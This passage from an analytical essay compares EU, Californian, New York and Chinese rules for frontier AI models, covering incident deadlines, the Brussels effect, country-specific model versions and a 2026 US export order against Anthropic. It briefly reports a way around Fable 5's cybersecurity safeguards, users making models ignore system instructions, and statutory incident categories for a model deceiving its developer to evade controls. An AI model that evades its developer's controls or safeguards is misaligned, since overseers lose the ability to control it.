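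Governments can avoid such conflicts by agreeing in advance on how each will request data held in the other's territory. The United States and Britain have done so for electronic evidence of serious crime. The EU and China have no comparable agreement, as Mei notes, so a developer with logs in Beijing must ask the Chinese authorities for permission. Decree 835 allows exemptions from its bans, but CMS found no public example of the ministry granting one.

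## Following the strictest rule everywhere

A developer that cannot rely on courts or governments to resolve a conflict between national rules may try to avoid it by finding the strictest rule it faces and following it in every country. This is the commercial form of the most-protective rule, the principle that when several laws could apply, the one giving the most protection should prevail. In the legal form, legislation requires courts to apply the more protective law in private disputes. A company adopts the strictest standard voluntarily, because one product costs less than several.

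### When a court must prefer the protective law

The EU applies the principle to consumer contracts. Article 6(2) of Rome I (EUR-Lex) lets a company and a consumer choose the law that governs their contract. But if the company does business in the consumer's home country or directs its business there, the consumer keeps the protections that the home country's law makes compulsory, whichever law they choose.

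Suppose the subscriber in Lyon accepts terms that choose California law, and French law lets her cancel within 14 days. She would still have 14 days if California law allowed only 7, but she would have 30 if it allowed 30, because the choice of California law is valid and the article only stops it from making her worse off. Companies may not hide this protection from customers. In *VKI v Amazon* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a clause choosing Luxembourg law was unfair if it gave consumers the impression that only Luxembourg law applied.

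For environmental damage, Article 7 of the European Union's Rome II Regulation normally applies the law of the place where the damage occurs, but the claimant may choose the law of the country where the event that caused it took place. Victims can therefore hold a chemical plant in a strict country to that country's law even if its waste flows into a lax one. The preamble justifies favouring the victim by the principle that the polluter should pay. In a 2021 climate case, a Dutch court accepted that Shell's adoption of its group policy in the Netherlands was an event that caused damage under Article 7, although an appeal court later overturned the order requiring Shell to cut emissions. Kannegieter (2025), in *Examining the Role of Article 7 Rome II Regulation*, reports criticism that the claimant's choice makes the article too broad.

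Rome II does not offer this choice for harm caused by AI. Article 7, which covers environmental damage, could help someone whose well was polluted by a data centre, but not someone harmed by following a chatbot's bad advice. Both rules depend on the court knowing whom to protect, and neither changes what regulators require.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU standards to other countries without any agreement to adopt them. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, describes two versions. In the de facto version, companies apply the EU standard to their products everywhere, as Apple and Google did with much of the GDPR. In the de jure version, other governments copy EU law, as Brazil did with its data protection law of 2020.

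Bradford's theory has five conditions:

1. The EU's market is large enough that companies want to stay in it.
2. The EU has the capacity to write and enforce rules.
3. It prefers strict rules.
4. The rules apply to inelastic targets, which means that companies cannot avoid them by moving elsewhere.
5. The product is non-divisible, which means that separate versions are impossible or cost more than they save.

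The EU market, with about 450 million people, seems large enough to keep frontier developers from leaving. Many leading American developers signed the Code of Practice, which they probably wouldn't have done if they had planned to leave. The EU's capacity to enforce its rules is less certain, because the Commission's powers over these models are new and its AI Office is small.

The EU's preference for strict rules is also less clear than it was for data protection. The AI Act covers more models and more risks than the American laws do, but Illinois is stricter on outside evaluation, New York requires some incident reports sooner, and China restricts political answers that no EU law covers. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

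AI developers cannot easily avoid the EU AI Act by relocating. The act applies to any model on the EU market, so a developer that moves its offices to Texas must still comply if it serves European customers. It can withhold a model from those customers, but then it loses the revenue.

Only part of the product is non-divisible. If a developer tests the shared weights for dangerous capabilities before its European release, Americans get a tested model too. The same goes for protecting the weights from theft. Labels, filters and system prompts, however, can differ by market. Bradford's conditions therefore suggest that EU rules on testing and security will spread further than EU rules on what a model may say.

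### Merging three sets of rules

Suppose a developer wants one compliance manual for the EU, California and New York from January 2027, when New York's law takes effect. The developer plans to use the strictest number on each subject.

The computation threshold looks like the easiest rule to set. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26, ten times higher, so the manual uses the stricter threshold of 10^25.

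Before comparing a model with the 10^25 threshold, the developer has to decide which computation to count. The American laws count integer operations as well as floating-point ones. Recital 111 of the EU act includes the computation spent on generating synthetic training data, which the American texts do not mention. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations on training and 3 × 10^24 on synthetic data. The total of 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, although the training run alone does not. To be safe, the developer should count everything that any of the three laws includes.

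Training compute alone does not determine which duties apply. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 operations as having systemic risk. In the two American states, the heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to frontier developers whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A manual that ignores this revenue test makes a small company do work that neither state requires. Following the strictest rule everywhere also means completing California's paperwork for a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, which California's law does not cover.

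### Combining the definitions of an incident

For incident reports, the shortest deadline in any of the texts is 24 hours. But the laws attach their deadlines to different events.

California and New York use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or injury;
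- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, through specified dangers such as biological weapons or cyberattacks;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

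The EU definition of a "serious incident" is wider, and one person's serious illness could meet it. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, the definition covers any malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

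Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires developers only to report "without undue delay". The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns this into limits of 2, 5, 10 and 15 days, with room for exceptional circumstances. It also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights, whether or not anyone is hurt. A developer that has not signed the Code has no fixed deadline. High-risk systems have separate deadlines under Article 73 of the act, two of which are also 2 and 10 days, according to the text on ai-act-law.eu. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents covers only those systems, according to Freshfields.

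California allows developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states require developers to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

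To merge these rules, the developer lists every event that any of them covers and gives each event the shortest deadline that any law sets for it.

| Event | First report due within | Where the deadline comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | California and New York |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU Code |
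| Any other critical safety incident | 72 hours | New York |
| Theft of weights, or another serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | EU Code |
| A death | 10 days | EU Code |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights rules | 15 days | EU Code |

If an event fits several rows, the shortest deadline applies. The table omits California's 15-day deadline because New York requires reports of the same incidents within 72 hours. The deadlines start running under slightly different conditions, so a careful developer starts counting all of them once it has good reason to believe that a reportable event has occurred.

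### One theft, two weeks of deadlines

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, so all three sets of rules cover it. At 9:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, its security team finds that an intruder has copied the weights, but nobody has been hurt. At 9:00 on 8 March, the developer learns that the intruder has used the model to attack a hospital. The attack has permanently destroyed the hospital's computer systems, one patient has died, and others are in danger.

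| What the developer knows | Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: weights stolen, nobody hurt | EU Code, cybersecurity breach | 6 March |
| | California and New York | No report due |
| 8 March: hospital disabled, one death, others in danger | California and New York, imminent risk | 9 March, 9:00 |
| | EU Code, critical infrastructure | 10 March |
| | New York, report to its AI office | 11 March, 9:00 |
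| | EU Code, death | 18 March |
| | California, report to the Office of Emergency Services | 23 March |

(The example assumes that a death in an attack with the stolen model counts as a result of the theft, which a lawyer for the developer might dispute.)

A manual that combined the shortest deadline with the American definition would cause the developer to miss the Code's deadline for reporting the theft. Under that definition, there is no critical safety incident until someone is hurt, so the developer would send its first report on 9 March, three days late. Applying the 24-hour limit to every event in either definition would be lawful but wasteful, because the developer would have to report every serious illness or property loss within a day, often before it knew what had happened. Under the merged schedule, the developer reports the theft to the AI Office by 6 March and the attack to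 all the authorities by 9:00 on 9 March.

The example also shows that even the strictest rule in a set can leave a gap. The American 24-hour duty applies only to a critical safety incident, and three of the four kinds of incident require harm that has already happened. If the developer had learned on 5 March that the thieves were about to attack the hospital, neither state's 24-hour rule would clearly have required a warning.

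The reports are easier to merge. California and New York require the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The Code's first report covers more, including the chain of events, the harm and the developer's response. The Code also requires updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. One form could hold all of this, though each authority would then receive details that only another had requested.

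### How long to keep the records

The Code requires signatories to keep technical documentation for at least 10 years after a model's release, and incident records for at least 5 years. California and New York have a narrower rule, under which a developer that redacts part of a document it publishes under their transparency rules must keep the full version for 5 years. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421* gives the New York wording.

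The longest retention period, 10 years, does not always end last. If a model goes on sale on 1 February 2027, the 10-year period ends on 1 February 2037. But if an incident involving the model happens in March 2034, the developer must keep the records until at least March 2039. The manual should therefore tell staff to keep each record until the latest date that any rule sets for it.

A policy of following the strictest rule everywhere should not tell developers to keep everything for as long as possible. Incident records may contain users' conversations, and the GDPR forbids companies from keeping personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. A longer retention period is stricter by a safety regulator's standard but more lenient by a privacy regulator's. The Code partly avoids this conflict by letting developers redact what other EU law protects, so they can remove users'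 names and keep the account of what the model did.

### When no rule is the strictest

One rule is stricter than another if every way of running the model that complies with the first also complies with the second. For example, a three-day reporting deadline is stricter than a 15-day one. But in many pairs of rules, neither is stricter. The more cautious option is not always the stricter one either, since China's 2024 security test limited refusals as well as requiring them.

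It may also be unclear whom the strictest rule should protect. Suppose one state protects possible victims by requiring developers to alert the police when a user threatens to hurt someone, and another protects users by forbidding developers to disclose their users' conversations without a court order. A court that applies Rome I does not have this problem, because the regulation already favours the consumer.

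Content rules raise a further difficulty, because restrictions add up even when they do not contradict each other. If 40 countries each banned answers to a different 1% of questions, a model that obeyed all of them would refuse 40%. Real bans overlap, so the total would be lower, but it could only rise as more countries added bans. Users in the most permissive country would lose the most answers, and their government might object.

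### The FTC's letters of August 2025

The American government has already objected to this approach. On 21 August 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson sent letters to more than a dozen technology companies about foreign rules on content and encryption, including the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act and Investigatory Powers Act. The last of these can require companies to weaken their encryption. According to Ferguson, the EU law gives companies an incentive to censor speech outside Europe too. The FTC's published list of recipients includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which all develop AI models, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

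The letters were aimed mainly at companies that simplify compliance by applying one policy worldwide, rather than at Europeans regulating Europe. *FTC Chair Warns Tech Firms*, by Ridgway, Simon and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, describes two ways this practice might break Section 5 of the FTC Act. It could be deceptive, because Americans do not expect a company to censor them to satisfy a foreign government, especially if it doesn't tell them. It could also be unfair to impose foreign censorship standards on Americans when the foreign law doesn't require it.

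A company can answer a charge of deception with a clear notice, as the FTC's proposed 2026 statement would allow. A charge of unfairness is harder to answer. By statute, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. If every major chatbot had the same European filter, telling users about it would not help them avoid it.

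Ridgway and colleagues advise companies to tell Americans when a foreign government's demand prompted a change, but also to check whether the foreign law forbids them to say so. Britain's act generally forbids a company to reveal that it has received an order about its encryption. A company that weakened its encryption worldwide could therefore face action from the FTC if it kept silent and from the British government if it explained why. It could avoid both by weakening encryption only for British users, if the order allowed that.

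I don't think the censorship theory has a strong legal basis. A chairman's letter is not binding, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as protected expression. A company that follows European hate-speech rules everywhere could defend this as its own editorial choice. The warning about encryption has a firmer basis, since the FTC has brought many cases against companies that broke promises about data security.

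The letters do not mention the AI Act, and the FTC would find little to object to in most of the merged manual. Reporting a theft of weights sooner, for example, does not censor anyone. A developer would face greater risk if it built a filter for European speech law and left it on for Americans.

The letters do not appear to have led to an enforcement case by early December 2026, but the wider dispute has continued. MediaPost's *FTC Mulls Crackdown On YouTube Content Moderation* (2026) reported in August that the FTC was considering a lawsuit over YouTube's removal of users' videos. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the American government has announced it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn a €120 million EU fine on X. Neither step settles whether a company may apply a foreign rule to Americans.

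### Whether the AI Act has a Brussels effect

Crum reports that researchers disagreed about the EU AI Act's influence outside Europe even before it took effect. Siegmann and Anderljung expected it to shape corporate practice and foreign law. Engler expected some influence, but thought many companies would separate their European operations or find ways around the rules.

Crum prefers a different account, which the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin call experimentalist governance. On this view, governments that face the same uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another's results and copy what seems to work, with no single government leading. Crum argues that AI fits this account because its risks are less well understood than those of earlier digital technologies. The AI Act also relies heavily on procedures whose content regulators and companies still have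 to work out, so it gives other countries a less complete standard to copy. Crum made this forecast in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

The American texts support CSIS's view that the shared measures developed in parallel rather than spreading from Europe, though they don't rule out European influence on the details. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act.

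The evidence of copying between American states is much clearer. New York's incident definition matches California's almost word for word, and its legislative findings repeat California's praise for AI in "wildfire forecasting and prevention". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as a move towards California's law that could make compliance easier for companies in both states. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

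Governments that want common rules do not necessarily choose the most protective ones. New York began with a stricter bill but brought most of it closer to the weaker law, keeping only a few tougher points such as the 72-hour deadline.

Evidence of a de facto Brussels effect has to come from duties that only the EU imposes. A published safety framework is weak evidence, because California requires one too. The Code's promise on copyright opt-outs, which extends beyond Europe, is better evidence. The roughly fifteen models that CSIS found between the two computation thresholds would be better still. If their developers run the EU's safety tests and then sell the same weights in America, Americans get models that were tested because of EU law. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, or whether the developers would have run the tests anyway.

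The evidence so far suggests that EU rules have a modest effect. Companies and researchers had already begun a shared practice, and the EU probably extends it to more models and risks and adds deadlines. There is little sign that the EU is setting the world's rules for what chatbots may say.

### Voters who had no say

If the effect did become strong, a person in Ohio would use a model whose limits came from legislators she cannot vote out, even if her own representatives had debated the same rule and rejected it. Companies can lobby in Brussels, but most of their American customers cannot. People in small countries would be even worse off, because a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for them if their parliament disagrees with the rule.

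Defenders can reply that a company that follows EU law in Ohio does so by choice, as when it sells the same car in two countries, and that Ohio remains free to pass its own law. American courts accept a similar result between states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. The Court said that companies that sell in several states must normally follow the laws of each.

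This reply applies better to pork than to a model's weights. A farmer can keep some pigs in larger pens for California and raise the others as before, though at a cost. But if a developer leaves material out of a model's training data to comply with European rules, an Ohio law can't put it back.

The objection also depends on what the rule protects. A thief who steals a model in Ohio can use it against a hospital in Lyon, so French voters have good reason to care how American companies guard their model weights. They have much less reason to care which political arguments a chatbot offers someone in Ohio.

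## Offering different versions in different countries

A developer can give each country its own version of a product, so that one country's rules don't affect users elsewhere. This also removes most direct conflicts between national rules. Car makers do this when they put the steering wheel on the right for Britain and on the left for France. With an AI model, the approach works well for some parts of the product and not at all for others.

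### From blocked countries to separate weights

The developer adds instructions, filters and account rules around a chatbot's weights, and can change these for one country much more easily than the weights themselves.

| Layer | Requirements it can meet | Main cost | What it cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Most rules that apply only where the service is on offer | Lost customers | Use through other companies' products or downloaded copies |
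| Account checks | Age limits; bans on certain customers | Delay and loss of privacy | What the model tells people who pass |
| System instructions | Notices, language, tone, simple limits on topics | Very little | Habits from training, which can override the instructions |
| Input and output filters | Bans on particular content | Harmless requests blocked; upkeep in each language | The answers the model would give without the filter |
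| Fine-tuned variant | Rules on how the model must answer | Extra training and new safety tests | The data behind the original model |
| Separate weights | Rules on training data | Another full training run | The first model, which keeps its own legal duties |

Developers usually block a country by checking users' IP addresses, which show roughly where a connection comes from, and sometimes also check phone numbers or billing addresses. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company closed ChatGPT to users in Italy for about four weeks. It returned with an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. Apple held back its AI features from iPhones in the EU until spring 2025, citing European competition law. Privacy and competition rules, rather than AI safety rules, kept these products out.

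Blocking does not always keep a model out of a country. Users can get around a block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes their connection appear to come from another country. If a developer closes its own app to Europeans, its model may also still be on the EU market, because the AI Act covers models that reach Europeans inside another company's product.

Account checks can establish identity as well as location. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check the company has introduced for a few uses. Users photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a selfie, and an outside firm holds the images. Businesses supply their legal name, address and registration number. These details are enough to enforce an age limit or exclude a named company, but many people will not want to submit a passport to use a chatbot.

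System instructions are the cheapest layer and take effect immediately, but the model may not follow them every time, and users can sometimes get it to ignore them. Businesses that connect their own software to the model through an API (a programming interface) often write the instructions themselves.

A filter is separate software, often a smaller AI model, that checks a request before the main model answers it, or the answer before the user sees it. In January 2026, after people had used xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, X said it would block such images in places where they are illegal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that filters are imprecise. The company deliberately set its cybersecurity filters to catch many requests that were probably harmless, and a stricter one it added in June flags more routine coding work. When that filter blocks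 a request, an older model answers instead. A developer could likewise send questions from some countries to another model.

But a filter can only withhold answers, and some rules require the model to give them. China's 2024 security test, for example, required answers to most permitted questions. To comply, the developer may have to fine-tune the finished model, which means training it a little further on selected examples.

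Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI was working with G42, a technology group whose chairman is the Emirati president's brother, on a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. It would use the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. Everyone else in the country would get the global version, except for content that Emirati law prohibits.

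According to Albergotti, OpenAI does not retrain its models from scratch for local markets because that would cost too much. Each fine-tuned variant still needs its own safety tests, since further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Fine-tuning also cannot satisfy a rule about the original training data. If a country forbade training on newspapers that had opted out, a model already trained on them would break the rule even if it were fine-tuned never to quote them.

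### What a developer cannot divide

Training data, published reports and the results of pre-release tests are the same for every country. Even if a developer runs a test only because the EU requires it, its staff in California will also know about any dangerous capability the test reveals, and the company's published safety framework may require them to act.

Agents, which are models that carry out tasks by operating other software, raise a newer problem because one task can involve people in several countries. A Korean tourist in Paris might ask an agent running on a server in Ohio to negotiate with a landlord in Toronto. The developer could apply French or Korean rules to what the agent tells the tourist. But the agent is also dealing with the landlord, and a setting tied to the tourist's account won't show that Canadian rules might matter. If the agent then passes work to another company's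 agent, the first developer may not know which country the second agent serves.

Open-weight models are the hardest to restrict by country, because anyone can copy the files. Meta's 2024 licence for Llama 3.2 did not grant people living in the EU, or companies based there, any rights to the versions that could read images, although Europeans could still use products that others had built on those versions. Such a licence will deter a company with a legal department, such as a bank, but individuals can still download copies that other people have posted.

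### Chinese political limits in downloaded models

Researchers have to run a downloaded copy of a Chinese model on their own computers to measure the political limits in its weights separately from the filters on the company's website.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, did this in September 2025 with three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared their answers with those of four American models on questions where the Chinese Communist Party promotes its own account. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many claims that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading. A repeat by a neutral party would be useful, because an American government agency decided which claims counted. Still, the test shows that the limits remain in place outside China and without DeepSeek's website.

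In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that politically sensitive details in a prompt could make DeepSeek-R1 write less secure code, even when those details were irrelevant to the task. In tests on a downloaded copy of the model, 19% of programs had severe security flaws when the prompt contained no irrelevant details, compared with 27% when it said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement that China bans. No Chinese rule calls for insecure code, and CrowdStrike suspected that the flaws were a side effect of training the model to respect political limits. The result concerns one model from early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

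Users abroad can remove such limits if they have the skill and the money. In February 2025, the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 with about 40,000 prompts on subjects that China censors. It released the new version as R1 1776 and reported that the model answered those questions with almost no loss in reasoning ability. But someone has to repeat the work for each new Chinese model, and a company that installs one to write software may never think to check it for political censorship.

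### The order to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality in time.

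The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required a government licence before any foreigner could access the two models and threatened civil and criminal penalties, as News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

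If the order had named a list of countries, Anthropic could have blocked most users in those countries that evening by IP address. But an IP address does not show nationality, and an identity document often doesn't establish whether someone is a foreign national under the letter's definition. A driving licence may not show nationality. The definition also excludes lawful permanent residents of the United States, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and a Canadian passport does not show whether its holder has that status.

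Business customers were harder still. Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a company's internal tools and agents can send requests to a model automatically. Any foreign employee who uses such a tool is therefore using the model indirectly, and Anthropic can't identify those employees because it sees only the customer's account.

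The government was concerned about safeguards after researchers at Amazon reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity protections. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the finding was minor and that weaker models, including other companies', could do the same things.

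### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal provisions cited in the letter. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second, in the Commerce Department's export regulations, lets officials tell a company that it needs a licence if an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

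The department had often sent private letters of this type, called "is-informed" letters, to stop sales of chip equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. It used a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence to impose a ban that also covered civilians of other nationalities, such as a Danish dentist.

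Lawyers also disputed whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might control: the weights, dangerous outputs, and all access. The letter covered all access, but the weights fit export law best. Because they never leave Anthropic's servers, controlling them would affect only foreign employees who work with them. Some outputs might also count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks.

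Between 2009 and 2014, export officials published three opinions saying that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. According to Harvard Law Review, a "release" of technology also has to reveal the technology, and a model's user sees only its answers. The government could reply that a rival can train a copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States expressly excludes the version of a program that customers run, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it.

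The critics have the better argument about ordinary users, though not about foreign employees who handle the weights. No court has ruled on either point. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The company's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (quoted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

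### Eighteen days

The department first relaxed the order on 26 June, when a second letter allowed Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter left the controls on Fable 5 in place, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Checking organisations instead of people solved the nationality problem.

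On 30 June, the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use, and work with the government on how it releases future models. The department may reimpose the controls if the company breaks these promises or circumstances change. Anthropic had also trained the stricter filter mentioned above, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The dispute over who could use the model therefore changed how it behaves for all users, including those in countries that had not asked for the change.

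On 18 June, members of Congress from both parties asked the department what standard it had applied and whether other models with similar abilities would face the same treatment. At a hearing in July, the export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, said other departments had not reviewed the letter and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said companies now knew the agency had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate before a release. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

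R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where officials can track physical goods. The June order seems to be evidence against this for hosted models, since a single letter to one company cut off access worldwide within hours. The argument is stronger for open-weight models, because no company could have complied with such an order.

A later American rule uses a criterion that companies can check. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). A data centre operator can look up a corporate customer's parent before signing a contract, but a chatbot provider cannot check the citizenship of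 hundreds of millions of users overnight.

### When a court orders a change for the whole world

Separate versions help only if the law accepts them. Courts have considered this question for search engines and social networks, and three judgments cover most of the arguments.

The first concerned a person's right to have search engines remove certain links from the results for their name. In 2015, the French data protection authority, CNIL, told Google to remove such links from every version of its search engine. Google removed them only from its European versions, and later offered to hide them from anyone searching from the person's home country. CNIL rejected the offer and fined Google €100,000. The judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (2019) records that all the national versions used the same databases and index. National versions of a chatbot similarly use the same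 weights.

The Court nevertheless allowed Google to treat its EU and non-EU versions differently. Google had to remove the links from its versions for all EU countries and discourage people in the EU from reaching them through other versions, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-507/17* (2019). The Court noted that many countries do not recognise the right to have links removed or balance it differently against access to information. EU law doesn't require worldwide removal, but national authorities may still order it where appropriate, as IPPT's *Google v CNIL* (2019) explains. France's highest administrative court cancelled the fine in 2020.

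Nine days after the CNIL ruling, the same Court decided a case about a Facebook comment that Austrian courts found defamatory of Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then a leading Austrian Green politician. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18 Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019) held that EU law lets a national court order Facebook to remove identical comments, even worldwide, if international law permits. The order may also cover equivalent comments, but only if the message is essentially unchanged and Facebook can find them without having to assess each one itself. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, critics said the term "equivalent" was vague and could lead to severe limits on speech.

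Canada's Supreme Court went furthest in *Google v. Equustek* (2017). Datalink was unlawfully selling products based on Equustek's trade secrets and kept moving to new web pages, and Google had removed pages only from its Canadian results. By seven votes to two, the court upheld an order that Google remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, because the internet's "natural habitat is global", as Gowling WLG's *Supreme Court of Canada upholds global injunction* quotes it. An order limited to Canada would not have prevented the harm, and Law Times' *Injunction with worldwide effect* adds that Google could make the change easily and could later ask for the order to be changed.

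A federal court in California then held that American law protected Google from the Canadian order and granted it an injunction. Google asked the Canadian court to lift the order, but the judge refused in 2018. American law allowed Google to list the websites but did not require it to, so Google could obey the Canadian order without breaking American law. The US Supreme Court had reasoned the same way about the London insurers in *Hartford Fire*.

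### The same reasoning applied to a chatbot

Suppose a chatbot keeps telling people that an Austrian politician took bribes, and a court in Vienna orders the developer to stop it. The developer offers to filter out the claim for users in Austria. Under the reasoning in *CNIL*, the court should probably accept some geographical limit, because countries balance reputation and free speech differently. *Equustek* would justify a worldwide order only if a narrower one failed. In that case, Datalink had customers in many countries, whereas most of the people whose opinion matters to an Austrian politician live in Austria. She would have a stronger case for a wider order if her career depended on a post in Brussels or New York.

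Blocking every wording of an accusation is harder than limiting the block to certain countries. Facebook had to find copies of a fixed text, but a chatbot can phrase the same accusation in many different ways. A broad filter might also block the true statement that a court had found the accusation false. The limits in the Austrian case would help the developer, but they came from a law that protects companies hosting other people's words. A chatbot composes its own words, so a court might not apply those limits.

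A filter also suits the court better than retraining because it can apply in one country. Retraining shared weights would change the answer everywhere, even if the judge meant to protect people only in Austria. In Canada, it counted against Google that compliance was easy, but the difficulty of a new training run would count in the developer's favour. If the weights are open, even a worldwide order would reach only the copies on the developer's own servers, because the developer does not control copies on other people's computers. The Canadian order likewise required changes only where Google controlled the search engine.

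### What OpenAI and Anthropic allow

The most detailed published policy on adapting a model to local law is OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), which says that localisation may change ChatGPT's language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If the law requires ChatGPT to omit something, each affected response will state what type of information is missing and why. ChatGPT will also identify anything it adds. Some limits apply to every deployment, including a ban on helping with weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance.

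OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's public rules for how its models behave, does not allow localisation to override its principles "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government can therefore get ChatGPT to leave something out by passing a law, although users will see that something is missing.

The promise about balanced facts covers products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. It may not cover a version that the Emirati government uses internally, for which the UAE reportedly wanted a political line. OpenAI's rule against undermining participation in civic life would still apply, but the company would have to decide how one-sided that version could be before breaking it. The notices could also fail in the countries where they matter most, because a censor may object to a message that says the answer is incomplete, as in the Tiananmen example.

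Anthropic's best-known restriction limits who can use its models rather than how they answer. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused service to companies more than half owned by firms from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. Like the November chip rule, this policy separates customers by ownership, which a developer can check for a business but not for an anonymous user.

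### Different answers and different protection

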